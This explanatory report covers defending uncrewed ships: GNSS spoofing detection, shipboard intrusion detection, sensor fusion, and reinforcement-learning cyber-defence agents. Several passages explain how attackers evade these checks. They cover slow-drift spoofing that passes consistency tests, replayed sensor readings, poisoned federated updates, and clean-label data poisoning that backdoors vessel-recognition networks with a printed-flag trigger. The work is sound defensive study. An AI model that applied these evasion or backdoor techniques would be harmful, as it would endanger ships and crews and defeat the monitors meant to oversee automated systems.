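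An attacker can weaken the test by jamming before spoofing. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that powerful jamming makes receivers lose the true signals and search for new ones, and they then lock on to a false signal that is louder than the noise. During the jamming, the ship's predicted position also becomes less accurate. If the ship predicts its position from its heading and its speed through the water, an unknown current of 0.5 m/s can carry it 300 m from the predicted position in ten minutes. With σ at 300 m, a false position 400 m from the prediction gives a *d*² of only 1.8. Inertial sensors do not depend on the current, but a constant error of 0.001 m/s² in measured acceleration causes a position error of about 180 m over the same ten minutes.

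After the three or four hours that interference typically lasted in the Gulf, the same current could have put the predicted position off by more than 5 km. A ship should therefore apply stricter checks to a position that returns after an outage, and steer by it only after a second source confirms it.

### A drift too slow to notice

A false position that moves slowly can pass the test every time, because the navigation system corrects its own estimate towards the satellite position after each check. The estimate therefore follows the false position.

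Suppose the false position moves sideways at 1 m/s, as in the earlier example of the ship pushed towards a shoal. The ship checks its position once a second and each time moves its estimate a third of the way towards the satellite position. The gap between the predicted and satellite positions settles at 3 m, because each correction is then 1 m, the distance the false position moves between checks. With a standard deviation of 10 m, *d*² is 0.09, so the ship could run aground without triggering an alarm.

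Gradual spoofing is a known method of attack. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites a slowly varying spoofing algorithm intended to avoid several checks that combine satellite and inertial data. Faragher mentions speculation that Iran may have used spoofing to make crews believe their ships were still outside its waters. A gradual change in the reported position would suit that purpose better than a sudden jump.

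Accumulating the small errors helps, because random errors tend to cancel out over many checks while the drift always points the same way. The average of *n* independent errors has a standard deviation of 10/√*n* metres, so for a steady 3 m gap the test value becomes

*d*² = (3√*n*/10)² = 0.09*n*

This passes 13.8 after 154 checks, so the ship detects the drift in just over two and a half minutes, when it is about 150 m off its track. That is slower than the 60 seconds assumed in the shoal example, but the onboard software would still have time to turn the ship.

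An attacker who uses a slower drift can take the ship further off its track before being detected. At 0.1 m/s the gap settles at 0.3 m, and the same test needs more than four hours to detect it. By then the ship is about 1.5 km off its track, ten times as far as with the faster drift. A check against the ship's own motion mostly limits how fast an attacker can lead the ship off its track. The fixed rule described earlier would have acted at 53 m, because it compares the satellite position with radar and a charted coast, and a reference that stays in place limits how far the ship can stray.

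Designers often use a *cumulative sum* instead of an average, because it does not require a guess about when the attack began. For errors in one direction, the sum after check *n* is

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ − *k*)

and the alarm sounds when *S* passes a limit. The allowance *k* makes the sum fall back to zero when nothing is wrong. Without it, small innocent errors would add up to an alarm. For example, a compass misaligned by half a degree makes a ship at 12 knots appear to slide sideways at about 5 cm/s. Any test sensitive enough to catch an attacker at that speed will also raise an alarm about the compass.

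### Sources that depend on the same signal

A second source helps only if it does not use satellite positioning itself, which can be hard to arrange. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026) reports that the Royal Institute of Navigation surveyed more than 100 experts and 300 captains and found that radar, speed logs, ship's clocks and satellite communications often take in satellite positioning data. Many of these devices do not need the data for their main job.

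If a speed log takes its speed from the satellite receiver, the prediction will move with the false position. The difference between them will stay near zero, and the test will miss the attack. A buyer should ask for a list of everything connected to the receiver, then unplug the receiver's antenna in harbour and see which instruments stop working or change their readings. Unplugging the antenna shows the effect of jamming but not of spoofing, so a tester should also feed the receiver a false signal, using a cable so that the signal doesn't reach other ships.

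Near land, radar matched against the chart is the natural second source of position. In open sea there are fewer options. Depth sounder readings can be compared with the charted seabed where its depth varies enough. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, argues for using signals from other satellites, such as communications satellites, as a back-up. Cameras can track the sun and stars in clear weather. AIS is a poor choice in a spoofed area because nearby ships may also be broadcasting false positions.

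### What several ships can show together

Spoofers in war zones often affect every ship within range, which can help a remote operations centre detect false positions. Raymaker and colleagues looked for this pattern in position reports that satellites and shore stations collected from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The ships were real, but nobody took measurements on board.

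Raymaker and colleagues first examined each ship separately, using a Kalman filter to predict its next position assuming constant speed and heading. Their software flagged any report that was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. An episode began when at least 70% of the reports within 30 minutes were implausible. They then kept only places where several ships had such episodes together, which excluded broken transmitters and tankers that faked their own positions to evade sanctions.

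The study found 31 hotspots, 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen of those 22 matched incidents already on record and nine were new, including one in the Gulf of Mexico where the reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped at once on 31 December. Nobody knows the true number of spoofed ships, so the study cannot give a detection rate. To measure false alarms, the researchers checked 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. The median share of ships flagged was below 0.1%, and no port exceeded 1%.

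In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) also record an event only when reports from several ships agree. They found that harmless faults, such as data gaps and ships that seem to jump back to port, could still be recorded as events in busy waters. They caution that position reports alone do not establish who or what caused an event.

This approach suits route planning better than emergencies. The false line in the Red Sea was there in January, four months before MSC Antonia ran aground, so an owner could have written the area into a ship's operational envelope as one where satellite positions need confirmation. But a detector that waits half an hour for errors of 5 km is no use to a ship 500 m from a shoal. It would also miss an attack on a single vessel. Raymaker and colleagues deliberately discard anything that affects only one ship, so their method would treat a carefully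 spoofed uncrewed ship as one with a faulty receiver.

### Intrusions in networks and machinery

Inside the ship, defenders have three main ways of detecting an intruder, and each misses something the others can catch.

*Known signatures* are patterns specific to an attack, such as part of a malicious file or a request that exploits a particular flaw. They raise few false alarms, and operators save time because they can identify the problem from the alarm. They would have suited the 2026 tanker intrusions, in which attackers used a flaw that was already public. They cannot detect a new attack until somebody writes a signature for it and the ship receives it.

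Models that learn a network's normal traffic can detect an attack without a description of it. They suit control networks because the traffic is repetitive. A controller may poll the same valve for its position every second for years. A model can learn which devices communicate, how often and with what commands, and then flag a maintenance laptop that starts writing to the ballast controller at night. It may not flag an intruder who controls the navigation system and sends ordinary rudder orders at an ordinary rate. If malware is already on the network during training, the model also treats the malware's traffic as normal.

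Models of the physical process ask whether the readings make sense together. For an engine's cooling water, the heat removed is

*Q* = *ṁc*Δ*T*

where *ṁ* is the flow, *c* the heat capacity of water and Δ*T* the rise in its temperature. Suppose the water enters at 30 °C and leaves at 40 °C. If an intruder halves the flow while the engine gives off the same heat, the water leaves at 50 °C. Faking the flow reading is then not enough, because the outlet temperature gives the attack away. The intruder has to fake that as well, and also any readings from the engine block that depend on it.

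Many relationships on a ship can't be described by a simple equation. Fuel use, for example, depends on speed, wind, waves, loading and how much weed has grown on the hull. A model can learn the relationship from the ship's own records, but it can't learn what those records leave out.

If every reading passes through a controller that an intruder has taken over, the intruder can defeat any physical model by recording an hour of normal running and playing it back while doing something else to the engine. The replayed readings will agree with each other perfectly. At least one sensor therefore needs its own wiring to the detector, and the detector should not run on the controller it monitors.

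### Results from a ship-specific detector

In *VessiGuard*, presented at a 2026 conference, Kanumuri, Rachakonda and colleagues tried to combine these methods. They point out that network detectors usually have no information about the ship's physical state, while engine-fault detectors ignore navigation. Their system monitors movement and machinery together.

The system combines two models, an *autoencoder* and an *isolation forest*. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a stretch of data and then tries to rebuild it. When trained on normal voyages, it rebuilds normal movement more accurately than strange movement, so a large error suggests an attack. The isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random, and an odd reading, such as a sudden fall in fuel level, ends up on its own after only a few splits. The system scores each model's result from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm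 when the weighted average passes a threshold.

The researchers used both vessel movements recorded once a minute and simulated engine temperature and fuel data. They then inserted false tracks, drifting sensors, sudden compass flips and periodic noise. The system detected 94.2% of the false movements and 92.8% of the sensor faults. It found sensor faults in less than four minutes and false tracks in five to eight minutes.

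These results are promising but don't show how the system would perform at sea. No attack took place on a real ship, and some of the inserted faults were easy to detect. For example, a fixed rule would also catch a fuel gauge that drops to zero within a minute. Kanumuri and colleagues define accuracy as the proportion of true anomalies detected, so their figure of 94.2% doesn't measure false alarms, which depend on the threshold the owner sets.

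Detection speed matters as much as accuracy. In the shoal example, the ship had 500 seconds. If detection took five minutes, software on board could still turn the ship with 110 seconds to spare, but operators on shore would be too late. If detection took eight minutes, neither could turn it in time.

Averaging the two scores can also hide spoofing. With equal weights, a spoofed ship that scores 0.9 on movement and 0.1 on machinery gets 0.5, the same as a ship that is slightly odd in both respects. This case is likely because spoofing often doesn't affect the engine, at least at first. Raising an alarm when either score is very high would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms.

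Evidence on intrusion detection in ships' networks is weaker still. *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of research from 2015 onwards, concludes that AI significantly improves the detection of threats. It also found that about 30% of the studies relied on small or simulated datasets and about a quarter tested their models only in simulation or with synthetic attacks. Researchers often trained models on data from ordinary office networks, where traffic is far less regular than on a control network. About one study in ten took no account of attackers who try to fool the model. Given how much of the data was simulated or came from other kinds of network, the review's conclusion is more optimistic than the evidence allows. An owner should ask a supplier for results from a ship with similar equipment, including the number of false alarms per day.

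### How many alarms are real

A detector that checks once a second and has a false alarm rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example, raises about 8.6 false alarms a day, or 3,154 a year. If the ship suffers one real attack a year and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it, about one alarm in 3,500 is real on average.

If an operator ashore spends three minutes on each alarm, as in the shoal example, the alarms from ten such ships would take more than four hours a day. With so many false alarms, the operator would probably learn to ignore them well before a real attack.

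Catching more attacks hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about one alarm in 3,150 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level helps far more, and so does changing what counts as an alarm.

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the attack | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 3,154 | 90% | 1 in 3,500 |
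| One detector with a tenth of the false alarm rate | 315 | 90% | 1 in 350 |
| One detector, with alarms grouped in twenties | 158 | 90% | 1 in 175 |
| Two independent detectors that must agree within a minute | 38 | 81% | 1 in 48 |

Grouping works because false alarms often come in bursts. For example, when a generator starts, the voltage can dip and cause a dozen sensors to give strange readings for a minute. Software can combine these into one alert. The table is based on bursts of 20 alarms. If false alarms were spread evenly through the day, nearly three hours apart, grouping would barely reduce the number of alerts, so an owner should check the timing of past alarms before relying on it.

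Requiring two detectors to agree is more effective at reducing false alarms. If both had to raise an alarm in the same second, there would be about one false alarm every three years. But the detectors react at different speeds, so the rule has to allow some time between their alarms, and allowing a minute raises the rate to 38 a year. Requiring agreement also lowers the chance of catching an attack, since each detector catches 90% of attacks and both have to succeed. A ship can reduce this problem by requiring agreement only for drastic actions, such as entering a fallback state, and sending single alarms to a log that someone ashore reads once a day.

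The calculation holds only if the detectors' false alarms are independent. If just 1% of one detector's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other, such as heavy rolling in a storm, that adds about 32 false alarms a year and nearly doubles the total. Two models trained on the same data from the same sensors are likely to share far more than 1% of their false alarms. A radar check on the position and a network monitor are likely to share fewer, because they have much less in common.

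The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on location. In waters where a ship meets one real episode of spoofing a day, about one in 11 alarms from the single detector in the table would be real. In mid-ocean, the same alarm is far more likely to be a fault. It therefore makes sense to use a lower threshold for position alarms in known hotspots and a higher one elsewhere. The owner has to load the map of hotspots before departure, and the ship should not choose its threshold by satellite position alone, because a spoofer could then raise the threshold by making the ship appear to be outside a hotspot.

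### Detection with nobody aboard

Remoteness makes most of this harder. A detector has to run on the ship's computers because the link to shore cannot carry all the data to a data centre. A control network running at 100 megabits per second would produce about a terabyte a day, and sending that ashore at 2 megabits per second would take 50 days. The ship has to reduce the traffic to short summaries on board, and investigators lose anything the summaries omit unless the ship stores a copy. Making the models small enough is a lesser difficulty, since Kanumuri and colleagues designed theirs to run on hardware that a vessel can carry.

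Lack of attack data is a bigger problem. Most ships have never had a recorded serious intrusion, so models are trained only on normal operation, and testers have to invent the attacks. A fleet of identical ships can combine what their models learn. The 2025 review describes *federated learning*, in which each ship trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This uses less of the link's capacity and keeps the raw data private. However, an intruder on one ship could send false changes that make the whole fleet's models ignore an attack, so the owner should test each shared model before any ship uses it.

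A ship's normal behaviour changes when it is empty, when weed covers its hull or when a technician has replaced a pump. A model trained in the Norwegian Sea in summer may raise false alarms all winter. Kanumuri and colleagues left one port's data out of training and tested their system on it to see how well it worked in unfamiliar places. Retraining at sea would keep a model up to date, but an attacker who changes the ship's behaviour a little each week could get the model to treat those changes as normal, just as slowly drifting false positions can shift the position estimate. One precaution is to keep the last approved model running alongside the new one and to report ashore when their outputs begin to differ.

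Model updates have to be small enough to send over the link. Sending a model with 400,000 parameters of four bytes each over a back-up link of 10 kilobits per second would take 21 minutes. Kanumuri and colleagues designed their model so that adapting it to another ship changes only about 5% of the parameters. An update of that proportion would take about a minute to send in this example, though approving it may take much longer.

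An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to inspect the machinery when an alarm is doubtful, but extra sensors can help check it, such as a camera pointed at the rudder stock, a microphone near the engine and a thermometer on a pipe. These are cheap compared with the machinery, but they need their own route to the detector, or an intruder can falsify their readings along with those from the ship's other sensors.

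The ship can also test itself by moving the rudder two degrees at a random moment and checking that a separately wired gyroscope registers the turn. An intruder who is playing back old readings will not have that turn in the recording. Engineers call this *physical watermarking*. It uses a little fuel and adds some wear, and the ship should not do it in a narrow channel, or so often that real faults become hard to tell from the tests.

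Rules on detection still tend to be written for ships with somebody on the bridge. In October 2026 the Japanese classification society ClassNK extended its guidelines to ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing and warn the crew. On an uncrewed ship the warning has to reach software that can act on it. Besides reporting spoofing, the warning needs to give the time of the ship's last confirmed position, the sources that disagreed and the likely error in metres, because a response that is safe with an error of 50 m may put the ship aground with an error of 5 km.

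## Protecting the AI that recognises other vessels

The software that keeps lookout on an uncrewed ship relies on information that outsiders can control. The ship's camera records whatever is painted on another boat's hull, and its AIS receiver picks up any message in the right format, true or false. An attacker can use either to make the ship turn, stop or hit something without breaking into its computers. Because there is no crew aboard to check by eye, the software has to detect the deception itself.

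### From a contact to a turn

A contact is anything a sensor reports as a possible vessel or obstacle. AIS supplies its identity, position and motion, and a camera shows what it looks like, as *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains. Radar also detects vessels that broadcast nothing. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a shipboard system that combines all three, which they tested on 135 minutes of data from a voyage near Zhoushan, China. It works in four steps:

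1. It compares the latitude, longitude, speed and course of each AIS contact with those of each radar contact, and pairs the ones that differ least.
2. It averages the two positions in each pair, giving more weight to the sensor with the smaller expected error.
3. A neural network finds vessels in the camera picture. The software works out each one's bearing from its distance to the centre of the picture, and its rough range from its height in the picture, since nearer vessels appear lower.
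4. It matches these vessels to the averaged contacts by bearing and range.

The navigation system then calculates how close each contact will pass and decides whether to turn.

Liu and colleagues designed the system for accuracy and did not consider attackers, and their settings show why that matters. The weight on the AIS position is

*w* = σ²(radar) / (σ²(radar) + σ²(AIS))

The value of σ² is 0.00000001 for AIS and at least 0.000081 for radar, so AIS gets more than 99.98% of the weight. Two contacts can still count as a pair if their latitudes differ by 0.015 degrees, or 0.9 nautical miles, provided everything else agrees. If the ship is heading east and another vessel on a collision course broadcasts a position 0.9 miles too far north, the averaged position would be almost exactly the false one, and the ship would detect no need to turn. At a range of three miles, the camera would show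 the vessel about 17 degrees away from that position, a gap that a system built to resist attack would treat as a warning.

### Where an attack gets in

*Altered images* contain small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. A common method calculates how the network's error depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attacker. In an example from Tam in *Securing our oceans*, an altered image led a model to label a warship as a person. The attacker has to change the images between the camera and the network while the ship is under way, which requires access to the ship's computers.

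With *printed patches*, the attacker puts a similar pattern on a real object, such as another boat's wheelhouse. The attacker needs no access to the target ship, but the pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light and through spray.

*False identification signals* are cheaper still, because AIS does not authenticate its messages. One transmitter can announce a tanker that does not exist.

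An attacker can compromise the recognition network before the ship sails by *poisoning its training data*. The attacker can alter the pictures the network learns from to install a *backdoor*, which makes the network behave normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, comes into view. *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) studies *clean-label* poisoning for autonomous ships. In this kind of poisoning, the attacker subtly alters the pictures but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the tampering.

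### The Plymouth tests

The University of Plymouth studied attacks on marine AI from December 2022 to December 2024 in its Secure AI within Marine Autonomy Systems (SAIMAS) project, supported by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The university's *SAIMAS* page lists the project's aims, which included good practice for every stage of an AI system's life and the use of several sensors as a defence. The first paper, *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), reported that attacks had different effects at sea than in the laboratory.

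Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) then turned this experience into a procedure in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Their procedure has five steps: agree the scope, gather information, try the attacks, report the results with remedies, and test again after the repairs.

They applied it to Bauza, an experimental uncrewed vessel that operators control over Starlink. When the link fails, an AI module takes over. It continues the mission if its one forward camera shows nothing, and stops and waits if anything appears. The module had no defences against adversarial attacks. For dangerous tests, the team used a smaller craft with the same software and controlled the throttle manually.

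Poisoning the training data was among the most effective attacks. The team wrote malware that altered the training pictures and delivered it on a USB device that imitates a keyboard. Windows 11's antivirus software did not detect the malware. The poisoned model recognised vessels normally until one displayed a multicoloured printed flag. The model then stopped reporting that vessel, and the test craft ran into it. Bright patterns worked at longer range than camouflage colours, as did larger patterns than small ones. Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack, but they also made it harder for the model to recognise real vessels.

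The other attacks were less conclusive. A patch on a boat's wheelhouse hid the boat from the model, but the team added the patch to the picture digitally, and the model had detected the boat with only 57% confidence without it. Altered images also worked, but the team considered them impractical because an intruder with access to the camera feed could probably take control of the vessel more simply.

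The team also trained a network to find poisoned pictures. It found 71% of them, and 88% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. At that rate, it would miss about 290 of every 1,000 poisoned pictures, and Walter and colleagues cite research suggesting that poisoning less than 0.1% of the data can be enough for an attack to work. Testing the finished model on clean pictures does not help much, since a backdoored model behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger. It is better to keep attackers away from the data. An owner can record a hash of every picture when it is collected, check the hashes just before training, and store them on a computer that the training machine cannot change. This will not catch pictures that were poisoned before collection, which can happen with pictures from a public website.

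In March 2025, *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* extended the work to the systems around the AI and combined the results into one case study of a poorly secured ship. This was sensible because the 2023 poisoning attack had depended on ordinary malware and an unprotected computer.

### How the fusion score works

In 2023 the Plymouth team had recommended using more than one sensor. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested that advice with a method they call Data Fusion Cyber Resilience. The software puts the camera view, the radar display and the AIS display into a single image. Three neural networks, one for each sensor, search it for contacts and give each contact a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust that figure:

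- Does another sensor that ought to detect the contact report it too?
- Do the positions agree? The software converts positions on the radar display into positions in the camera picture. The conversion is imprecise, so it allows for a spread of likely positions around each contact.
- Do the sizes agree? A classifier compares the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo.

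If *C*₀ is the original confidence, the final score is

*C* = *C*₀ + δ₁*s*₁ + δ₂*s*₂ + δ₃*s*₃

where *s* is +1 for a check the contact passes and −1 for one it fails. The developer chooses each adjustment δ (Walter and colleagues mention 0.3 as an example), and the software keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score is therefore a rating and not a probability. A contact with a score of 0.8 does not have an 80% chance of being real.

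The system shows the score to a remote operator and does not delete doubtful contacts. If the ship lost its link to the operator, the navigation system would have to act on the score alone, and the experiments did not cover this.

### What the tests measured

Walter and colleagues report their results as a reduction in *loss*, the gap between the system's confidence and the truth (1 for a real contact, 0 for a false one). Their main measure is the average squared gap. If the system is 0.7 confident in a false contact, the squared loss is 0.49. If a defence lowers that confidence to 0.57, the loss falls to about 0.32, roughly a third lower. But the detectors report anything above 0.3 confidence by default, so the false contact would still appear on the screen. A 35% reduction in loss therefore does not mean that the defence stopped 35% of the attacks.

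The data came from Bauza, which recorded its radar, camera, chart and AIS displays off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. The team also ran demonstrations at sea, but the figures below come from attacks added to recorded scenes. They compared the fused system with the same detectors without the checks. They also tested three standard defences: JPEG compression and added random noise for altered images, and training on attacks for patches.

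| Test | Loss without fusion | Loss with fusion | Reduction | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | Not compared |
| Altered images | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.195 with JPEG compression |
| Patches in the camera view | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.199 with training on patches |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | Not compared |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | Not compared |
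| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | Not compared |

Fusion worked perfectly against patches and single false contacts because no other sensor confirmed them. It did far worse against three or five false contacts at once, though slightly better against five than three. Walter and colleagues argue that extra contacts give the checks more information, which fits the improvement from three to five but not the drop from one to three. That drop probably occurred because some false AIS and radar contacts were close enough together to confirm each other. With three false contacts, the system's average confidence in them was still 0.69.

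The result for altered images probably has a similar cause. All three networks examine the same combined image, and the researchers tuned their changes to raise the radar and AIS confidence together. A single altered image therefore produced false evidence from two supposedly separate sensors. A ship could avoid this weakness by taking data directly from the radar and the AIS receiver instead of reading pictures of their displays.

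Every attack in these tests created a false contact, and none hid a real vessel. Hiding one is usually more dangerous, as the 2023 collision showed. Walter and colleagues suggest that their method would also help against hidden vessels and poisoned models, but they did not test either. Without an attack, most real contacts scored higher with fusion, but the published spread implies that at least one scored below 0.23. The detectors would normally have reported that contact, and a ship that ignored low scores would have missed it.

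### When the sensors disagree

In this example, which uses invented figures, each check adds or subtracts 0.2, the score is capped at 1 after each check, and the ship turns for a contact that scores at least 0.5.

| What the sensors report | Starting confidence | Checks passed | Final score | What the ship does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS reports a tanker ahead, but radar and camera show open water | 0.8 | None | 0.2 | Holds its course, correctly |
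| AIS reports a tanker, radar shows a small echo in the same place, and fog blinds the camera | 0.8 | Presence and position | 0.8 | Turns for a tanker that is not there |
| AIS and radar both show a tanker, both falsely, and fog blinds the camera | 0.8 | All three | 1.0 | Turns for a tanker that is not there |
| The camera shows a real wooden boat, which radar and AIS miss | 0.7 | None | 0.1 | Holds its course and hits the boat |

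Fusion improves the decision in the first case, because a ship that relied on AIS alone would have turned, perhaps towards a shoal the attacker had in mind.

In the second case, an attacker has anchored a buoy where the false tanker is supposed to be. The size check detects the mismatch, but the other two checks outweigh it. The developer could raise the penalty for a wrong size to 0.6. If the software limited the score to 1 after each check, the score would rise to 1 after the first two checks and then fall to 0.4, so the ship would not turn for the tanker. If it applied the limit only at the end, the total would be 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the ship would turn. Walter and colleagues give both versions, one in their step-by-step procedure and the other in their final formula, so a buyer should ask which one a product uses. Even if the software rejects the tanker, the ship still has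 to avoid the buoy.

In the third case, the sensors share a weakness. Many radar displays also draw AIS contacts. If the software mistakes those symbols for echoes, a single false AIS message will appear to come from two sensors. Poisoning can have the same effect if the owner trains all the networks on one infected computer. A false satellite position, by contrast, makes vessels that report their true positions look suspicious, because it shifts every AIS contact the same distance and direction from its radar echo.

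The fourth case is the most serious because a collision is so much worse than an unnecessary turn. If it is a thousand times worse, the ship should turn whenever the probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%. A threshold of 0.5 may be reasonable for deciding which contacts to highlight for an operator, but it is far too high for deciding which ones to ignore.

### Patches and disguises in later work

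Later studies suggest that printed patches are a real but limited threat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested patches meant to hide attack boats from a camera on shore. They hid the boat in 18% to 29% of attempts when the attacker knew the model or a closely related one, but in only 5% to 8% when the target was a different type of network. Severe glare or spray raised the rate by up to 22 percentage points. In 420 attempts, no patch made the model mistake an attack boat for a harmless one. These tests were digital, and each rate is based on only 33 to 37 pictures.

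Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, had more success against detectors that find ships in overhead images. Their patches worked in 49% to 58% of cases, compared with 7% to 11% for random patterns, so the patches did more than cover part of the ship. Patches still worked in 31% to 50% of cases on models they were not designed for. But all the models were versions of the same network, and a ship's own camera views other vessels from the side. Together, the two studies give an owner some reason to run two different types of network on the same camera, because the second would probably detect many of the vessels that a patch hides from the first.

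Reifschneider's results also support combining sensors. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, the radar still detects it, and a simple rule can raise an alarm when a radar echo has no matching vessel in the picture. But an attacker can defeat that rule without AI by disguising an attack boat as a fishing boat or a yacht. The camera and radar then both detect a vessel, and the camera gives it a harmless label. Houthi forces have used fishing boats in this way in the Red Sea.

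To catch such boats, Reifschneider compares what a vessel looks like with how it moves. The software raises an alarm if what appears to be a pleasure boat approaches the protected site at more than 10.9 knots. This caught 94% to 95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots that began within four nautical miles, while a speed limit alone caught about 12%. With both tests in use, the software also flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels and 12.3% of harmless pleasure boats. If a boat approached at an angle and turned towards the site at the last mile, the typical warning was only half a minute. The simulations used recorded AIS tracks in place of radar.

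The method would need changes before a ship could use it, because a ship, unlike a harbour, moves. A ship heading towards an anchored yacht at 12 knots would already be above the limit on approach speed, even though the yacht is still. The software would have to subtract the ship's own motion and count only the other vessel's movement towards it.

### Choosing between the defences

Training on attacks adds little computing load at sea because all the work happens beforehand. In the 2025 tests, it reduced the loss from patches by only 22% and slightly lowered the model's normal accuracy. The team used just 197 patches, about a tenth of the training data, so using more might give better results. The training would still mainly prepare the network for attacks like those its developers anticipated.

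Filtering with JPEG compression worked best against altered images, cutting the loss by 61%, compared with 35% for fusion. Compression discards fine detail, which removes many of the attacker's changes but can also erase a small boat in the distance. Its results varied more from scene to scene than fusion's, and it does not protect against false AIS messages. An attacker needs access to the ship's computers to alter its images, so most owners would gain more by protecting the camera feed.

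Combining sensors deals with the widest range of attacks, including the cheap ones that need no access to the ship. The fused system took 0.28 seconds to process a scene, compared with 0.10 without the checks, but the extra 0.18 seconds hardly matters to a ship that needs a minute or more to turn. The value of combining sensors depends on how independent they are, which an owner can test by falsifying one input at a time and checking whether the others change.

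Slowing down helps when the sensors disagree and it is unclear which is right. A ship making 12 knots reaches a contact half a nautical mile ahead in two and a half minutes. At 4 knots it takes seven and a half, which gives the camera more views from different distances and may give an operator time to look. However, slowing down does not help if a patch or trigger has hidden a vessel from the only sensor in use, because the software then has no conflicting data to make it slow the ship. Slowing down also gives an attacker a way to delay the ship. Anyone who could block Bauza's link and float an object in front of its camera could have made it stop and wait.

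A reasonable compromise is to let any one sensor make the ship more cautious but to require strong evidence before it ignores a contact. If AIS reports a large tanker two miles away and several radar sweeps show open water there, the ship can safely carry on. If only the camera reports a small boat, the ship should slow down and keep clear, because radar can easily miss a wooden hull among waves.

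## Letting software respond to an attack

An uncrewed ship that has to respond to an intruder by itself can rely partly on fixed rules. Security teams already use *playbooks*, lists of steps that software carries out when a particular alarm goes off. But a playbook covers only the situations its writers foresaw. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), by the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, argues that playbooks also take too little account of the mission. Frazer-Nash led a British defence research programme on the subject from 2022 to 2025, which studied cyber defence agents as an alternative.

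### What a cyber defence agent does

An agent works in steps. At each step it receives an observation, usually a list of numbers showing, for example, which computers have raised an alert. Its *policy*, normally a neural network, turns the list into a probability for each available action, and the agent carries out one of them. During training a reward follows each action, and the training software adjusts the policy to increase the total

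*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward 50 steps later keeps about 60% of its weight. If γ is 0.9, it keeps about half a percent, and the agent would take almost no account of a grounding that far ahead.

Most ship-like examples use four actions, which follow a standard US guide to handling incidents:

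- *Contain* cuts off an infected computer so that the infection cannot spread, which also puts the computer out of use.
- *Eradicate* removes the infection.
- *Recover* puts the computer back into service.
- *Wait* leaves everything as it is.

The order matters, because an agent that recovers a computer before cleaning it lets the intruder back in.

Agents need thousands or even millions of practice rounds, according to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024). Nobody can infect and reset a real ship that often, so agents train in simulation.

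### BMT's simulated ship network

The most detailed maritime study, from the British consultancy BMT, is *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024). It describes IPMSRL, a simulation of the network that controls a ship's machinery. The simulated network contains operators' consoles, local control panels, machinery controllers and switches, joined by a double ring so that one broken cable does not split the network. The critical equipment is the propulsion system and the chilled water plants.

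The attacker starts on one non-critical computer. The infection advances through stages based on a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, then spreads to neighbouring computers. Each infected computer then acts independently, so responding late may mean dealing with several infections at once. The researchers could make the attacker move directly towards the critical equipment, move at random or do a mixture of the two.

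Two agents defend the network. They win if they clear every infection and return every contained computer to service in fewer than 50 steps. They lose if the attacker infects any critical equipment. If neither has happened after 50 steps, the result is a draw.

Rewarding only the final result would give the agents little to learn from, so the researchers added smaller penalties. For example, the agents lost points for containing a clean computer and for acting on an infection that had already advanced, which encouraged them to act early. Agents trained with these penalties and a score for the final result won in an average of 3.2 steps. Agents trained only on penalties for the state of the network also won nearly every time, but took about ten steps.

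The study also compared two ways of training the two agents. Each agent has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and learns from a *critic*, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out. Agents that shared a critic reached a perfect average result after 800,000 training steps. Agents with separate critics averaged 0.966 after a million steps, which took about an hour of computing. Sharing a critic has no obvious security drawback on board, because an agent needs only its actor after training.

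The most useful experiment varied the chance that an alert reached the defenders. A win scores 1, a draw a half and a loss 0.

| Chance that an alert arrives | Mean outcome | Possible share of wins | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9995 | 99.9% to 99.95% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.996 | 99.2% to 99.6% | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 95.4% to 97.7% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 58% to 79% | 23.0 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 9% to 55% | 43.5 |
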